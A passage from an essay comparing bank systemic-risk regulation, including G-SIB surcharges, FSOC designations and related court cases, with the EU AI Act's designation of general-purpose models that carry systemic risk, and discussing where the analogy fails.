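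Mehta borrows one remedy from the rules against a different kind of manipulation by banks. Large banks can use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, and some chose assumptions that made the total look small. Under the latest Basel rules, the total a bank uses can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Mehta wants AI developers to publish both their own estimate of a model's risk and one based on standard tables, so that outsiders can see the gap.

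### One class or several?

A bank's surcharge rises with its score, but a model is either in the EU's class or outside it. The provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations has the same four duties as the provider of one trained with fifty times as many. However, the Commission's guidelines say that a provider's safety measures should be proportionate to the risks, so the Commission can expect more from the provider of a more dangerous model. Providers still have no published scale like the one banks use to look up their surcharge.

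*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) presents the G-SIB buckets, including the empty top one, as an example of how regulators deal with concentration. An empty bucket could also be useful for AI. Regulators could announce requirements for models more capable than any that exist, so that developers would know the rules before training one.

It is difficult to find a requirement that regulators could increase for designated AI models. Bank regulators can raise a capital requirement by half a percentage point and estimate how much safer that makes a bank. For AI models, Mehta suggests requiring hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and level of access. An hour with full access to the model counts as 1, and an hour using only the public interface counts as 0.2. If the testers are equally independent, 300 hours with full access would count for more than 1,000 hours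 through the public interface.

Mehta describes these weights as placeholders, and nobody knows how many hours would halve the chance of a disaster. Two or three broad levels would still be better than one, provided regulators based them on more than compute, but thirteen-indicator scores and half-point steps would suggest more precision than anyone has.

### Would published criteria survive in court?

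Detailed criteria protect a regulator that follows them and give challengers grounds to object when it doesn't. MetLife won its case partly because FSOC had said it would assess the company's vulnerability and then didn't. The EU's compute threshold is harder to challenge because it is written into the AI Act and leaves little to dispute except how a model's compute was calculated. Designating a model below the threshold is more like FSOC's task, because the Commission must weigh a list of factors without a formula.

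The Commission's procedure avoids one of the faults that MetLife alleged. Before rejecting a provider's argument that its model doesn't belong in the class, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. It must also give reasons for its final decision. The standard of evidence is demanding, since the provider must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

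But the Commission also promises in the guidelines to consider evidence other than compute, including benchmark results. If it rejected an argument by pointing to compute alone, it would repeat FSOC's mistake. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, EU judges expect the Commission to follow its own guidelines unless it gives good reasons for departing from them.

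A provider would bring its case to the EU's General Court, which gives the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions but checks whether the evidence is accurate, complete and able to support the conclusion. The American test is similar. The closest precedent is a case under the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that platforms above certain sizes are "gatekeepers" and uses the same "manifestly" standard. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation and lost in July 2024. The court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning but held that they had not affected the result.

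EU judges also have more remedies to choose from. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions setting Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees under another EU law, but left them in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the legal basis. Judge Collyer did not have that option in MetLife's case. So although the American lesson about following published standards applies in Europe too, a single mistake is less likely to end a designation there.

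### Ways out

GE Capital got its designation removed by selling more than half of its assets, which also reduced the damage it could do. An AI developer can't untrain a model to escape designation, but it can withdraw the model or argue that the model was never among the most advanced.

The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class, just as banks can't lower their scores by holding more capital. This is sensible, because users may find ways around safeguards. But a bank can avoid designation by becoming smaller or simpler, which benefits the public. A developer gains its exemption by showing that its model is weak, so its only incentives under the rules to make a strong model safer are the duties themselves and the threat of fines.

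A bank has about fourteen months to prepare for a higher surcharge, while an AI provider must comply as soon as its model meets the condition, even while the Commission considers its objections. If the Commission accepts those objections, the provider must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially. FSOC could use a similar rule for companies that take its proposed off-ramp and later rebuild their risky business.

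The EU could learn from FSOC's yearly reviews. The reassessment procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page covers only models that the Commission designated using the Annex XIII criteria, so it leaves out models that passed the compute threshold but have since fallen far behind the frontier.

### Models, developers and uses

Rules for AI developers resemble the entity-based approach in finance, and rules for particular uses of AI resemble the activities-based approach. A model has no exact counterpart in finance. It is a product, but thousands of other products may depend on it.

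Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with medicines to explain why they prefer to regulate developers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, because what a company does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes the drug more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, since developers keep running their models and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

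They also describe a danger much like that of the insurer that owned an airline's bonds and had sold swaps on the airline's debt. A developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Tests of each model might find little to worry about, but the two could be dangerous together, and a regulator would have to look at the whole company to notice the risk.

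Other risks call for rules with different targets. If hundreds of hospitals use the same model to make the same kind of decision, a rule for that use would cover all of them, including any that run a downloaded copy. Hacker and colleagues distinguish risks from a single model, several models failing together, models built into online platforms, and models built into public institutions. They argue that the AI Act's focus on the most advanced models leaves out many of these risks. The conclusion that financial regulators need rules for both firms and activities therefore applies to AI too, although AI regulators also need a way to identify dangerous models.

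### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that AI has no equivalent of capital, which covers a bank's losses after they happen. Safety testing may prevent an accident, but it can't absorb the damage from one. Money set aside for compensation could pay some victims but could not retrieve a stolen model. As Mehta notes, AI also has no lender of last resort. A central bank can supply cash in a panic, but no institution can do anything comparable once a dangerous AI system has spread.

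Regulators also have far less evidence for setting requirements on AI models than on banks. Researchers had decades of results from hundreds of banks, yet their estimates of the right surcharge still depended heavily on their assumptions. There is no similar record of losses from advanced AI models.

The slow timetable of bank regulation would be a serious weakness for regulating AI models. A bank's higher surcharge takes effect two years after the date of the figures it is based on. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they would be sixteen times as large by the time an equivalent AI requirement took effect.

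The harm also arises differently, because the G-SIB regime deals with what happens when a bank fails, while an AI developer can be profitable and well run even as criminals misuse its model or the model does damage that nobody intended. The closest match to a bank failure is a developer suddenly having to withdraw a model that other businesses depend on. Resolution planning is a useful example for that case, since customers would need time and a substitute.

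Some researchers think it is misleading to use the term "systemic risk" for both finance and AI. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk in the AI Act is less a concrete threshold for intervention than a stand-in for how little anyone knows about these models. Hacker and colleagues cite similar arguments that the label reflects caution under uncertainty rather than an identified threat to the stability of a defined system. A financial regulator can at least describe how losses would pass from one bank to another. Under the AI Act, the term can cover a cyberattack, a biological weapon and mass manipulation, which spread in different ways and call for different defences.

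Mehta acknowledges a related danger, that ratios and buffers could make AI regulation look rigorous without making anyone safer. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and running exercises, such as a simulated theft from a developer, to see whether the measures help people respond faster. This is a reasonable start, but the exercises would mostly test how well people handle an incident, and could not show whether developers with better scores are less likely to cause one.
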